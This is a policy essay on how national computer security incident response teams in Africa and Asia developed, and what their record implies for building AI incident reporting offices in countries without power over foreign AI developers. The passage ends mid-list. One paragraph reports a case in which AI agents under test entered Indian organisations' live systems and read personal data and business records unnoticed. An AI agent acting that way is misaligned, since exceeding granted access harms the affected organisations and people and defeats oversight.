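# Building AI incident response outside frontier-lab jurisdictions: lessons from computer emergency response teams in Africa and Asia

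## What national response teams do, and how they spread through Africa and Asia

A national computer security incident response team, or national CSIRT, is a group of specialists that a government recognises as responsible for dealing with computer break-ins, malicious software and similar emergencies in its country. Many teams still use an older name, computer emergency response team or CERT, which is a trademark of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, uses CIRT for the same thing. Since the early 2000s, governments in Africa and Asia have set up dozens of these teams, usually with foreign help, and many of the teams have been short of money, staff and contacts abroad since they were founded.

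Those governments now have to deal with AI incidents too. Their banks, hospitals and ministries use AI systems from a small number of foreign companies, and when one of those systems does harm, somebody in the country has to hear about it, work out what happened and get it fixed. Most of these countries have no legal power over the company that made the system. National CSIRTs have worked under much the same constraint with imported software for twenty years, so their record is the closest thing there is to evidence on how national AI incident response might survive or fail.

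### What a national CSIRT does

A national response team may sit inside or outside government, but its government must specifically recognise it as responsible for the country, according to Bills, Manley and Lord in *Enabling the Sustainability and Success of a National Computer Security Incident Response*, a guide from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Beyond that there is no agreed international definition, as Dominioni and Hinkel note in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Teams differ most in their constituency, the people and organisations they serve. Some serve everyone from ministries to private citizens, while others serve only the government or the operators of power grids and telephone networks.

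A hospital that finds its patient records encrypted and a ransom note on every screen can report this to the national response team by phone, by email or through a form the team has published. The *CSIRT Services Framework*, the standard catalogue of what response teams do, from their worldwide association, FIRST, describes receiving such reports as the most important task. The team acknowledges the report, asks for any missing information, checks that the cause is an attack rather than a failed disk or a wrong setting, and ranks the case against the others waiting. Its analysts study the malicious program and the hospital's logs to learn how the attackers got in, and advise the hospital on containing the damage and recovering. Meanwhile, the team coordinates with others. It asks an internet provider to cut off the attackers' server, warns other hospitals that run the same software, and writes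 to the company that makes the software or to the response team of the country where the server is located.

A national CSIRT can do little more than ask, warn and write. It usually has no power to enter a victim's network, and often none to make the victim answer its questions. The earliest teams could only issue alerts and recommendations, according to *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (Skierka, Morgus and colleagues, 2015). Many teams have gained authority since, but Bills and colleagues still write for readers whose team may have no legally binding authority over its constituents. Dominioni and Hinkel report that most national teams operate with "executive authority", but the phrase probably means that the teams belong to the executive branch, not that they have a right of entry. They also urge states to pass laws that would strengthen a team's authority to request information, which would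 be odd advice if most teams could already enter a victim's network.

Incident responders like to compare themselves to firefighters. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2023, Serge Droz of FIRST argued that firefighters do not stand in front of a burning house and debate whose it is. The comparison describes the responders' ethic well but not their powers, because a fire brigade, unlike a response team, may break down the door. Skierka and colleagues mention a comparison to centres for disease control, which fits a national team better because the team depends on others to report cases and works mainly through analysis, advice and warnings.

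FIRST groups everything a response team might offer into five service areas:

- Information security event management is the watching of networks for signs of trouble. A sensor at a ministry shows an office computer contacting a known criminal server at three in the morning, and an analyst decides whether it is a false alarm.
- Information security incident management is the handling of a confirmed attack, as with the hospital above.
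- Vulnerability management deals with weaknesses before or after somebody exploits them. A student finds a flaw in the online tax portal, and the team passes it to the developer and publishes a warning once a repair exists.
- Situational awareness means putting scattered facts together. Three banks report similar fraudulent emails in one week, so the team alerts all the others.
- Knowledge transfer covers teaching, advice and exercises, for example a rehearsal in which hospital managers practise a day without computers.

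No team has to do all of this, and FIRST does not recommend how good or how large a team should be. In a guide for teams that serve a single sector, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) advises starting with a few services the team can support very well and adding others as trust, staff and money allow.

### From the Morris worm to the African teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet to demonstrate how weak its security was. It spread far more destructively than he intended and paralysed computers across the United States. Skierka and colleagues recount that Morris anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but too late to help. The inquiry blamed poor coordination, because the network's many operators had no effective way to pass protective measures to one another. The US defence research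 agency DARPA then paid the Software Engineering Institute to set up a coordinating team. This first response team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), opened 15 days after the worm's release. Eleven teams, only one of them European, founded FIRST in 1990.

For some years, universities and research networks ran most response teams. The Dutch, German and Australian academic networks had teams by 1993. Governments provided more of the funding for the next group, which formed in Korea, Japan and Singapore around 1996 and 1997.

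Africa and the poorer parts of Asia set up national teams later. Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues surveyed 16 of these teams for *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries*, a study commissioned by the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise under its 2021 research programme. Tunisia's team started in 2004, Sri Lanka's in 2006, Mauritius's in 2008, and Egypt's and Côte d'Ivoire's in 2009. Zambia's started in 2012, Indonesia's in 2013, Nigeria's and Bangladesh's in 2015, Benin's in 2017, Malawi's in 2018, Botswana's in 2020 and Togo's in 2021. In the Pacific, Tonga's started in 2016, Vanuatu's in 2018 and Samoa's in 2019.

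The number of national teams is hard to pin down. Zongo (2018), in *Establishment of CERTs/CIRTs in the region*, an ITU presentation given in Abuja that August, listed 18 African countries with a national team and counted 103 teams worldwide. A later ITU count, running to 2020, put the totals at 19 in Africa, six of them new since 2018, and 131 worldwide. Adding six teams to Zongo's 18 would give 24, not 19, probably because ITU files Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia under its Arab region. Removing those five from Zongo's list and adding the six new teams gives 19. Lists also lag behind events. Benin dates its team to 2017 but is missing from Zongo's 2018 list. Any of these figures could be off by a few teams.

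Even so, the number of teams has clearly grown. Bills and colleagues put the world total at more than 130 around 2021, and the most recent figure, on ITU's *National CIRT* page, was 143 as of March 2026. In October 2023, Kaleem Ahmed Usmani, who leads the Mauritian team and was speaking for the regional association AfricaCERT, counted about 26 African countries with a team, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *CSIRTs* (2023). By August 2025, Dominioni and Hinkel listed 32, or 59% of African states, compared with 87% in Asia and 43% in Oceania. Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Senegal and Zimbabwe were among the African countries without one.

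Income explains much of the remaining gap. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), a survey of cybersecurity measures in 194 countries, found a national team in 89% of high-income countries and 46% of the poorest group. The index records whether a measure exists, not its quality, so an understaffed, poorly equipped team counts the same as Singapore's.

### Who built the teams

Few of the newer teams started without outside help. This help, usually called capacity building, was money, training, advice or equipment meant to leave a country able to do the work itself. It took four main forms and often involved the same organisations.

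Countries usually started with an assessment. According to Zongo, ITU sends a questionnaire, analyses the answers, visits the country and writes a report on how ready it is to run a team. ITU's *Cybersecurity for Digital Development* (2026) reports more than 85 assessments so far. Of the 33 African countries that ITU lists as assessed, 16 do not appear among the states with a national team in August 2025. Political upheaval accounts for some of those cases, and other countries may have had different priorities. But it matters that ITU pays for the assessment while the country, in Zongo's account, has to pay for the next two stages, designing and establishing the team.

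Building a team from nothing is the most expensive form of help. The design stage covers the team's mandate, place in government, services, premises and staffing. ITU and the country then install the tools, write the manuals, train the staff and hand over. By March 2026 ITU had established 24 teams this way and improved six, so it helped found roughly one in six of today's national teams. Its list includes Botswana, Burkina Faso, Gambia, Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia. In the Pacific, the equivalent role was played by APNIC, the non-profit body that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Hountomey and colleagues describe how it helped set up the teams in Vanuatu and in Tonga, where a grant funded by the Internet Society paid part of the cost, and how it paired new teams with experienced ones in the region. The World Bank mostly lent money. One of its digital government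 projects, for instance, paid for the Bangladeshi team.

Training was the most common and cheapest form of help. In November 2010 JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordinating response team, held a three-day course in Johannesburg for more than 25 engineers from across Africa, who practised reading network traffic on their own machines. Komiyama, who taught there, wrote afterwards that Africans should establish Africa's teams and that outsiders were "just supporters". The Software Engineering Institute sent instructors to Abidjan for a five-day workshop after Côte d'Ivoire's team asked the US State Department for help with floods of junk traffic that knock websites offline. Incident handlers from the country's telephone companies also attended, and the telecoms regulator supplied the translation, a cost that is easy to forget in a budget. The European Union put €11 million into Cyber4Dev, through which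 British, Estonian and Dutch agencies offered workshops, mentoring and advice on national strategy. Commonwealth leaders adopted a declaration on cybersecurity in London in 2018, and Britain then paid for reviews and training in member states. African experts also helped other African teams, as when Egyptians trained Tanzania's team in Dar es Salaam and did similar work for Uganda's.

Response teams test what they have learned in cyberdrills, where teams from several countries work through a staged attack and practise calling one another. ITU has run more than 60 cyberdrills since 2012, with participants from over 160 countries. AfricaCERT, which organises technical meetings with FIRST, added a continent-wide drill in 2021 and expected about 35 teams at the third, in Maputo in November 2023.

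### AI incidents, and who must report them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. Suppose a mobile-money company's AI fraud-detection model wrongly freezes the accounts of several thousand market traders, who cannot pay suppliers for a week. That is an AI incident, even though no attack took place. An AI hazard is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. If the company's engineers had discovered the problem in testing, before the model affected any customers, it would have been a hazard. This distinction follows the one the OECD drew in 2024. It matters because a duty to report incidents does not automatically cover near misses.

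Only a few governments can compel a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report either kind of event. Since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. The voluntary code of practice under the Act sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,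 sets a limit of 72 hours. Under broader rules in China, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to report illegal content they discover since August 2023, and network operators have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure, since 1 November 2025. All these reports go to authorities inside the jurisdiction. California's act lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign response teams. If Zambia or Sri Lanka passed a similar law, a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country would have little to fear from breaking it. The response teams in those countries can ask the developer for information, as any customer can, but they cannot set a deadline, demand records or punish a refusal, and they may never learn that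 an incident reported in Brussels or Sacramento also harmed people at home.

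## How well the existing teams work, and how far their record applies to AI

It is much harder to find out how well these teams work than how many there are. Many publish monthly or yearly incident counts, but these show only how much work arrived, and a team that nobody trusts will also have a low count. The fullest account of their working conditions is *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries Part 2*, by Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues. Hountomey works for AfricaCERT, which put together the research group with academics from Estonia and the United States. Canada's foreign ministry funded the work through the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), where governments, companies and international organisations share their experience of capacity building. Its survey responses probably date from 2022, because *Mitigating Global Cyber Risk Through Bridging the National Incident Response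 Capacity Gap*, a conference paper from that year by Dubois and Tatar, still described the survey as a plan.

### What 16 teams reported

Twenty-eight people answered the questionnaire on behalf of national teams. The researchers kept the 18 complete answers and merged three from Trinidad and Tobago into one, which left 16 teams. Ten are African, three are Asian (Bangladesh, Indonesia and Sri Lanka) and three are from Latin America and the Caribbean.

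One team had enough resources to do its job. Eleven had shortages that hurt the quality of their service, and four had problems serious enough to limit which services they could provide.

Staffing was the most common complaint. Fifteen of the 16 teams attributed their personnel problems to having too few people or poorly qualified ones. Some could not afford to hire experts, and others found too few in the country. Ten teams had less than $10,000 a year for training. International bodies helped with training, and 15 teams had used FIRST's and 13 had used ITU's.

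Most teams had under $50,000 a year for equipment and tools, and four of those had under $10,000. They relied on open-source software, which is free but needs skilled staff to adapt and maintain it. Four teams, a quarter of the total, had no reliable telephone and email for incident reports, and two had no reliable internet connection.

The teams also rated their own services. The table shows how many teams were at each level for seven of the 21 services in the questionnaire. Thirteen teams answered the question on watching networks, and 15 answered the one on software flaws.

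| Service | None | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting incident reports | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Coordinating the response to an incident | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Examining malicious files and forensic evidence | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Supporting crisis management | 0 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Watching networks for attacks | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Coordinating the repair of software flaws | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
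| Running exercises | 0 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Teams thought they were best at coordinating incidents, which mostly requires knowing whom to call, and worst at coordinating the repair of software flaws, where ten of the 15 offered a basic service or none. Repairs depend on the company that made the software, and nine of the 16 teams had little or no contact with technology vendors. Fourteen had at least moderate contact with cybercrime police, and 14 with the operators of power, telephone and other critical networks. Ten had little or no contact with the courts.

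Dubois and Tatar hoped for a representative sample of low-income countries but did not get one. The survey covered ten African teams, fewer than half of those that existed, and three Asian teams, too few to represent Asia. It also missed any team with nobody free to fill in a long questionnaire. Dubois and Tatar counted countries as low-income if their yearly income per head was between $875 and $10,725, but nine of the 16 countries are above that band on the survey's own figures for economic output per head. Those figures seem to allow for local prices, which makes poor countries look richer, but Uruguay and Trinidad and Tobago would be above the band on any measure. All this suggests that the typical team in a poor African country was worse off than the survey shows. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because the teams knew that organisations which fund and train them would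 read the results, and so had some reason to stress their needs.

The teams' self-ratings deserve less trust than their budgets. All 16 teams reported that they already collected data on threats in their country, at least at a basic level, but seven of them also listed this as a new service they planned for the next five years. Either they used "new" loosely, or some teams had rated themselves for work they did not really do.

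Later evidence on shortages is thinner but consistent with the earlier findings. In 2024 ITU reported that Africa had advanced more than any other region since 2021, but that many countries in every region still lacked skills, staff, equipment and funding. An earlier British project asked Commonwealth teams to score themselves against a standard model. The UK government's *Commonwealth nCSIRT Capacity Building Programme* (2021) reports that their most common problems were a lack of formal procedures and difficulty training and keeping staff.

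### What a maturity score proves

The British project used the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, or SIM3, the main standard for judging response teams. Its maturity scores rate how far a team has defined and checked its mandate, staff, tools and procedures. Don Stikvoort wrote the first version, in use since 2008, and the non-profit Open CSIRT Foundation now maintains the model. The original has 44 parameters: ten on organisation, seven on people, ten on tools and 17 on processes. *SIM3 v2 interim* (Stikvoort, Kossakowski and Maj, 2023) added one on dealing with the press. The foundation planned a full second version for 2026, according to *De-Facto Standards for CSIRTs and other security teams*, a page by TF-CSIRT, the association of European teams.

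An assessor gives each parameter a level from 0 to 4. ENISA (2019), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes the levels for a team's mandate. A team that has never discussed its mandate is at level 0. If the staff have a good idea of their assignment but nobody has written it down, the level is 1. The level is 2 if the team has written the mandate down for its own use, and 3 if the team manager has approved that text. Level 4 requires a mandate from higher management and a regular review, on higher management's authority, of whether the team fulfils it.

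The same scale applies to how a team resolves incidents. A team that relied on two veterans to deal expertly with every attack from memory would score 1 on that parameter, while a team that had never handled a serious attack would score 3 if its manager had signed a manual. Teams can claim level 4 on a topic that a national law explicitly covers, as long as they have put the law into practice internally. Stikvoort and colleagues warn that approved documents can become a "separate paper reality" if nobody uses them.

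*Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries Part 1*, a literature review by Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues, points out that SIM3 includes no measure of results. Security managers commonly track the average time to acknowledge an alert and the average time to complete the repair, but the survey's published results contain neither figure for any team. The British project's scores were low mainly because teams had not documented their procedures or kept the documents up to date. Uganda, Vanuatu and Brunei stood out for doing this well. Written procedures let a newcomer take over when an analyst resigns, but they do not show that Uganda's team handled attacks better than its neighbours did.

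ENISA sorts the levels into three steps. A basic team has approved documents on its mandate, constituency and authority, a working process for incidents, and a way for other teams to reach it. At the intermediate step, higher management regularly reviews most organisational matters. An advanced team also has approved procedures for nearly everything else, some of which higher management must review. In 2019 ENISA suggested that a team could become basic after one year, intermediate after three and advanced after five. It had in mind teams in the EU's own network, and EU law requires every member state to have such a team. The British project nevertheless recommended the same timetable to Commonwealth countries, although some of the countries at its workshops could not expect to pay for any dedicated staff in the near future.

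ENISA has since dropped the five-year timetable. *ENISA CSIRT Maturity Framework* (Dufkova, Stikvoort and colleagues, 2022) replaced the 2019 document and raised the minimum scores. It does not prescribe a path or estimate costs, because both vary too much between countries. The five years were a plan for European teams, not evidence of how long teams in Africa or Asia took. In a case cited in the literature review, assessors placed three teams in Ecuador, one each from government, academia and business, below the basic step, mainly because of unclear objectives and a lack of experienced staff.

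ENISA acknowledged that self-assessment is less objective than outside certification, and recommended that an experienced member of another team check the result. Dufkova and colleagues add that this check works best in person. They also caution managers against aiming for level 4 on every parameter, since the right level depends on the team's purpose.

### What a listing proves

An entry in ITU's index is weaker evidence than a good SIM3 score because the index does not measure quality. ITU counts 139 countries with a national team and 55 without. The 139 teams almost certainly exist, since ITU verifies the evidence that governments submit. The survey gives some idea of how much the index leaves out. Mauritius, Egypt, Indonesia, Tunisia and Nigeria all ranked among the top 50 countries in ITU's 2020 index, but only one of the 16 teams in the survey had enough resources, so at least four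 of those five countries' teams did not.

In a small test in 2014, Charl van der Walt, who ran the security company SensePost, tried the websites that an international list gave for the Kenyan, Mauritian, South African and Tunisian teams. Van Zyl (2014) reported in *Africa lacks computer emergency response team readiness*, from a conference in Johannesburg that May, that only the Mauritian site worked. The South African site was offline, Kenya's showed a notice that it was temporarily unavailable, and Tunisia's showed a message about blocking an attack, perhaps because a filter had mistaken an ordinary visitor for an intruder.

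This covers only four websites at one moment twelve years ago, and a site can fail while the team behind it still takes calls. Tunisia's team survived, since it answered the survey years later. But anyone who needed help that day and had only the list would have found one working site out of four. Some teams in the survey lacked reliable telephones or email, which suggests that some were still hard to reach in 2022.

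Anyone funding or judging a team can check this directly by sending a realistic report on a Saturday night and noting when the answer comes and whether it is useful. The result would be better evidence than a score or a listing. Some regional associations already do part of this. The one for Islamic countries, for instance, uses its yearly drill to check whether its members' contact points respond. An AI reporting office could run the same test on itself from its first month, before it has handled a real case.

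### Where the guides get their advice

Most other knowledge about national teams comes from guides by the organisations that built or trained them. The Software Engineering Institute has spent three decades developing teams around the world and has written frameworks and courses for them. The guide by Bills, Manley and Lord draws on that experience. For GFCE's *Lessons Learned Cyber Incident Management Capacity Building*, a working group that started in 2018 asked member organisations what had helped or hindered their projects. The organisations asked included the British Foreign Office and APNIC, which had both sent senior specialists from country to country as advisers.

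The members reported that projects worked better when they ran for years, followed a proper assessment of needs, and covered procedures as well as skills. This is plausible, but the members were judging projects they had run themselves, and they had no similar countries without a project to compare. GFCE recommends measuring outcomes, such as how effectively a new team handles the reports it receives, but concedes that this is rarely possible without a long engagement. The members also found that projects often focused too much on training, showed too little understanding of local institutions, and treated the country as a "recipient" rather than a partner. These criticisms are more convincing because the members had no motive to invent faults on their own side.

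The thresholds in the maturity models are also based on expert judgement. GFCE's *Global CSIRT Maturity Framework* (2020) attributes its stages to "extensive experience and expertise" among responders, and ENISA describes the basis for its own steps in almost the same words.

Agreement among the Software Engineering Institute, GFCE, ENISA, SIM3 and the survey is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources, because some of the same specialists worked on several of them. Stikvoort wrote SIM3, helped to write ENISA's framework and advised the survey's researchers. Tracy Bills, lead author of the Software Engineering Institute's guide, also advised them, as did Vilius Benetis of the Lithuanian company NRD Cyber Security, another of ENISA's authors. Recommendations that all these sources share, such as doing a few services well, therefore partly reflect the views of one circle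 of specialists. Their guides are good evidence that a problem occurs, because specialists who have worked in dozens of countries have seen it. They are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs or whether the recommended remedy works.

### From computer incidents to AI incidents

The argument for applying this record to AI is that an office handling AI incidents will draw on the same budgets, labour market, host agencies and foreign suppliers as the national CSIRT. The CSIRTs' troubles came mainly from these sources, so the AI office will have the same troubles. This argument does not depend on AI incidents resembling computer break-ins, and many do not.

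An AI office would draw on mostly the same money and people as a CSIRT, but its host agency and suppliers could differ. Whether it sits inside the CSIRT, a data protection authority or a new AI agency, the same finance ministry and many of the same donors will decide its budget. It needs people who can search large records, test a system and explain the result to a minister. Ten of the 16 teams in the survey already wanted better skills in data analysis, and banks and telephone companies hire from the same small pool. Host agencies overlap only partly. A health ministry could investigate harmful medical AI without the CSIRT, and it would have its own habits and its own standing with hospitals. AI developers are mostly not the companies that sell security tools, although Microsoft and Google do both, but an AI office would still depend on a few distant companies, much as a CSIRT does.

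The causes are harder to establish. The teams blamed a lack of money and staff, but the head of a struggling team is more likely to blame the budget than the management. GFCE found small budgets but also weak personnel practices, such as failing to recruit on merit or reward good work, which it noted often affect a whole civil service. At the British workshops, representatives of countries that had no team yet complained that political mandates and government roles kept changing, which wasted earlier efforts. Some of these countries had found money only after an attack hit a senior official or department. Political neglect may therefore explain the small budgets.

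This hardly affects the prediction, because neglect and bad personnel rules would hurt an AI office just as much. It matters a good deal for the remedy, since money alone would not fix either problem. The survey cannot settle the question because 15 of the 16 teams were short of resources, which leaves no group of well-funded teams for comparison. Togo's team supports itself through fees and can offer staff better incentives, which suggests that money counts, but it started only in 2021. The evidence on suppliers is weaker still. Hountomey and colleagues found little contact between teams and vendors, but they did not trace any failed response to this lack of contact.

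Even if the same causes are at work, AI incidents could differ enough to make the lessons misleading. An attacked hospital has the malicious file and the logs on its own machines, so a good analyst can investigate much of the attack without anyone else's permission. When a foreign company's fraud model freezes market traders' accounts, the mobile-money company may have little more than a score for each customer, while the developer keeps the model and the record of recent changes. Training more analysts, as the CSIRTs' history suggests, would then achieve less, which is a good reason not to copy a CSIRT's spending plan. But an AI office would face this difficulty in addition to the ones CSIRTs already have. Stikvoort and colleagues describe a team with large responsibilities and little authority as "a recipe for malfunctioning", and an AI office with no legal power over the developer would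 start in that position.

Many AI harms are not security breaches. If a bank's model unfairly turns down loan applicants from one region, there is no intruder to trace and no malicious file to study, and the bank may deny that anything went wrong. Settling the matter takes statisticians, lawyers and people who know lending, and perhaps a court, which is where the surveyed teams had their weakest contacts. This is a serious objection to copying the CSIRTs' technical services, but it applies much less to the lessons about receiving reports, ranking them and writing down procedures, which an office needs for any kind of complaint. Stikvoort and colleagues note that users can extend SIM3 beyond computer security, often with no significant consequences for the model.

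The office may also have no fix to pass on. A software company can usually correct faulty code and send every customer the same update, but an AI developer may not know why a model misbehaves, and retraining it may fix one fault and introduce another. The office may then only be able to advise local users to switch the system off or have a person check its decisions. It can give this advice without the developer's help, and CSIRTs' experience applies here because they already advise victims on containing damage.

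AI may also attract money that computer security never did. A minister who ignored the CSIRT may want an AI office, and donors may want to pay for one. But GFCE found that most funding for capacity building is only short or medium term, and advised projects to get local commitment to salaries and training. New money could therefore pay for a good launch but do little to keep the office running afterward. If the AI office paid better than the CSIRT, it could also hire away the country's few analysts.

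## Deciding who receives AI incident reports and with what powers

A country that cannot compel a frontier developer can still compel its own banks, hospitals, telephone companies and ministries. If a fraud model freezes several thousand mobile-money accounts, national law can require the mobile-money company to report the incident, hand over its records and release the money, even though the model's developer is outside the country's jurisdiction. A government therefore has to decide who receives reports and who holds these powers, and it can give the two jobs to different bodies. The reports could go to the national CSIRT, an existing regulator, a new AI body, or a university or civil-society group.

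### Four possible hosts

The national CSIRT already has a published address that foreign developers know how to find, a procedure for ranking cases, and contacts at banks and telephone companies. In October 2026 CERT-In, India's national team, announced that several AI companies had voluntarily told it about AI agents that entered the live systems of Indian organisations during tests and read personal data and business records. The organisations had not noticed, according to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), a blog post based on reports by TechCrunch and The Hindu. They therefore could not report the incidents, and the case depended on the developers' messages and CERT-In's own searches.

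To handle the full range of AI incidents, a CSIRT needs a legal mandate that extends beyond security incidents. Without one, its staff will correctly close a complaint about a biased loan model as "not a security incident". The team may also be in the wrong part of government. Bills and colleagues report that some national teams were placed in one ministry while the organisations they served belonged to another, which made their work difficult. Some teams regretted that the placement had not been planned more thoroughly, and others had followed outside advisers who did not understand how the government worked. AI would make this mismatch more common, because schools, clinics and welfare offices use AI systems too. A team in the communications ministry cannot easily make a public hospital explain why its triage software sent patients home.

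Trust is another problem. Participants at a 2018 workshop run by FIRST and the digital rights group Access Now warned that private companies may distrust a team inside an intelligence agency, and might not report incidents to a team inside a regulator that can fine them. These were opinions from one workshop, and GFCE, which published them, adds that either placement can work if the government takes specific steps to address the distrust.

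Unlike most CSIRTs, a regulator can demand records and order changes. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, for example, gives people rights against fully automated decisions, and the data commissioner can investigate and impose fines. A wrongly frozen account fits that law well. But a chatbot that tells farmers to use ten times the safe dose of a pesticide may involve no personal data, and a central bank would not take the case either. A country that relies on regulators needs a rule for cases that fall outside all of their remits. It also needs a written promise about how regulators will treat people who report incidents, for example that they will not fine a company solely because of what it reported voluntarily.

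A separate AI body could cover every sector and hire statisticians and lawyers from the start. It would need a statute or a cabinet decision, its own budget, and an agreement with the regulator of each sector it works in. The likely failure is a fight over who is responsible for AI. GFCE found that departments sometimes compete for the authority and money that come with a national CSIRT. In March 2009 Finland's national team began helping South Africa build one. The project was meant to run for a year but ended early. Grobler and Bryk, in *Common Challenges Faced During the Establishment of a CSIRT*, attribute this only to "unforeseen circumstances". But their list of steps starts with clarifying the mandate, which the usual guides left out, and they say they put it there because of their experience on the project. They also warn that an unclear mandate can cause rivalry and, at worst, end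 a project. Rivalry therefore probably played a part in South Africa, although they do not say so. An AI body would have even more rivals, since the ministries for technology, trade, science and justice could all claim AI as theirs.

A university or civil-society group can start collecting reports within weeks, without a new law. People who distrust the state may talk to it, and it can publish findings that would embarrass a ministry. Most of the well-known public AI incident databases are run outside government. They depend on volunteers and news reports, and they contain few cases from poorer countries (Agarwal and Nene 2026, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*). A local group would help to fill that gap. But it cannot compel a bank to answer its questions, and it will not learn of failures that are never reported to it or in the press. It would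 also need some legal protection, at least against defamation suits by the companies it names.

A country with few analysts would probably do best to start with its CSIRT receiving reports, while regulators keep their powers to demand records and impose penalties. The CSIRT could then promise confidentiality, and a regulator could deal with companies that refused to cooperate. The two would need a short written agreement on who takes which cases and what the CSIRT may pass on. If the CSIRT sits inside an intelligence agency or the police, the data protection authority or a university would be a better place to send reports. This recommendation is based on the CSIRTs' history and on reasoning, because nobody has yet compared the four hosts in practice.

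### How wide to make "incident"

GFCE's members ran into human rights problems in countries where the law did not define a security incident, or defined it so broadly that it included distributing offensive content. A team meant to help victims of break-ins may then have to police speech.

The risk is greater with AI because so much of what AI systems produce is text, pictures and video. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, includes in its definition of an AI incident deepfakes, misinformation, and threats to national security that result in "anti-state activity" or "societal instability". Raju and Ravindran had serious harms in mind, but an official could file a satirical video of a minister under any of these headings.

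A safer law would define incidents by the harm done: injury, lost money, denial of a service or benefit, or disruption of essential infrastructure. This would cover a pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice, without the law having to mention deepfakes. Harm to reputation is harder to cover, since a fake sexual video can ruin someone's life without costing them any money. The law could let victims report such videos themselves but not let officials report them on the state's behalf. Published principles may also help. One organisation told the 2018 workshop that it had based its response team's policies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that relations with outsiders became much easier.

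### Whether the law or the team comes first

Some governments have created a national response team without waiting for a law, which can take years. Tonga set up a Cyber Challenge Task Force in 2013, shortly after a fibre-optic cable from Fiji reached the country, and included a national team in its terms of reference. Andrew Toimoana, then the government's director of information, described the process in APNIC's *Lessons from establishing a national CERT* (2016). The government first chose to host the team in the information and ICT department of a large ministry that also ran disaster management, because the department already had suitable staff and equipment. Officials then visited the teams in Sri Lanka and Mauritius, and an advisory board helped write the terms of reference and procedures. The team opened in July 2016, about two and a half years after the idea first came up. Tonga's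 Cybersecurity Act dates from 2025, nine years later, according to Digital Watch's *Tonga*.

Vanuatu adopted a national cybersecurity policy in 2013 and then worked on a strategy that recommended a national team. The telecoms regulator invited 12 organisations to form a working group, chaired by an official from the government's chief information office. APNIC's *The road to a national CERT in Vanuatu* (2019) recounts that the group held exercises and hired a consultant to write the procedures before the team opened in June 2018. Ten months later the team had one full-time engineer and two contractors, and was waiting for the government to fund dedicated staff.

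The early policy does not seem to have given Vanuatu a quicker start or a larger team, though these are small island states where the officials involved can meet in one room. APNIC, which helped both countries, saw merit in both approaches in *Busy six months ends in CERT Vanuatu launch* (2018), which notes that the teams in Tonga and Papua New Guinea were meant to lead the writing of their countries' strategies. National teams disagree about the right order, according to Bills and colleagues, and many early teams helped write the first policies. Grobler and Bryk, writing after the South African project, say a team should have a legal basis by the time it starts work.

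Tonga's experience suggests that a written government decision naming the host can be enough to open a response team, with a statute to follow. An AI reporting desk could likewise take voluntary reports, advise victims and issue warnings without a new law, as long as the host's existing mandate covers this work or a minister extends it. It would need a statute to make an unwilling bank hand over records. If the staff note every refused request, the government will know which powers to ask parliament for.

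When the law arrives, it may also change the team's position. Vanuatu's *Digital Transformation Act No. 42 of 2025* (2025) took effect on 17 December 2025. Under the act, one government department sets the national AI framework, and its director issues permits for AI services and offshore digital service providers. A company that trades without a permit risks a fine of up to 20 million vatu, roughly $170,000. CERT Vanuatu operates under the same department, according to its *Cert May 2025 Bulletin* (2025). Companies that once reported to a team with no power to punish them may now wonder whether their reports will reach the director who issues permits.

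The Act also does little for AI incident reporting. It defines a cyber security incident as a threat to networks, systems and data or a breach of security rules, which leaves out a biased or faulty model. The director must report significant incidents to the minister and the National Security Council within 72 hours, but this deadline does not apply to companies.

### What four people should do in the first year

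According to Grobler and Bryk, the most common planning mistakes new teams make are offering too many services and promising 24-hour cover before anyone needs it. They recommend at least four full-time staff for two core services, publishing warnings and handling incidents. A full service in office hours takes six to eight people and a 24-hour service about twelve, with allowance for holidays and sickness. These are rules of thumb from around 2010, and Vanuatu opened with fewer staff, but they show how quickly staffing needs grow as a team offers more services and longer hours.

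A team's choice of which organisations to serve matters as much as its choice of services. Some national teams told Bills and colleagues that they did better by starting in a single sector, sometimes with a few hand-picked organisations. Other organisations became more willing to report once they saw that the team kept its promises. Earning trust this way matters most for a team that has no legal authority over those it serves.

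Suppose that a CSIRT in a country with a large mobile-money market gets four people for AI incidents. Mobile money is a sensible first sector, because a faulty model can hurt many poor customers at once, the operators keep records of every transaction, and the CSIRT already knows the telephone companies. In the first year the four should:

- agree in writing with the central bank and the data protection authority who handles which cases, before the first one arrives;
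- take reports during office hours from perhaps five chosen operators and from their customers, including customers who have only a basic phone;
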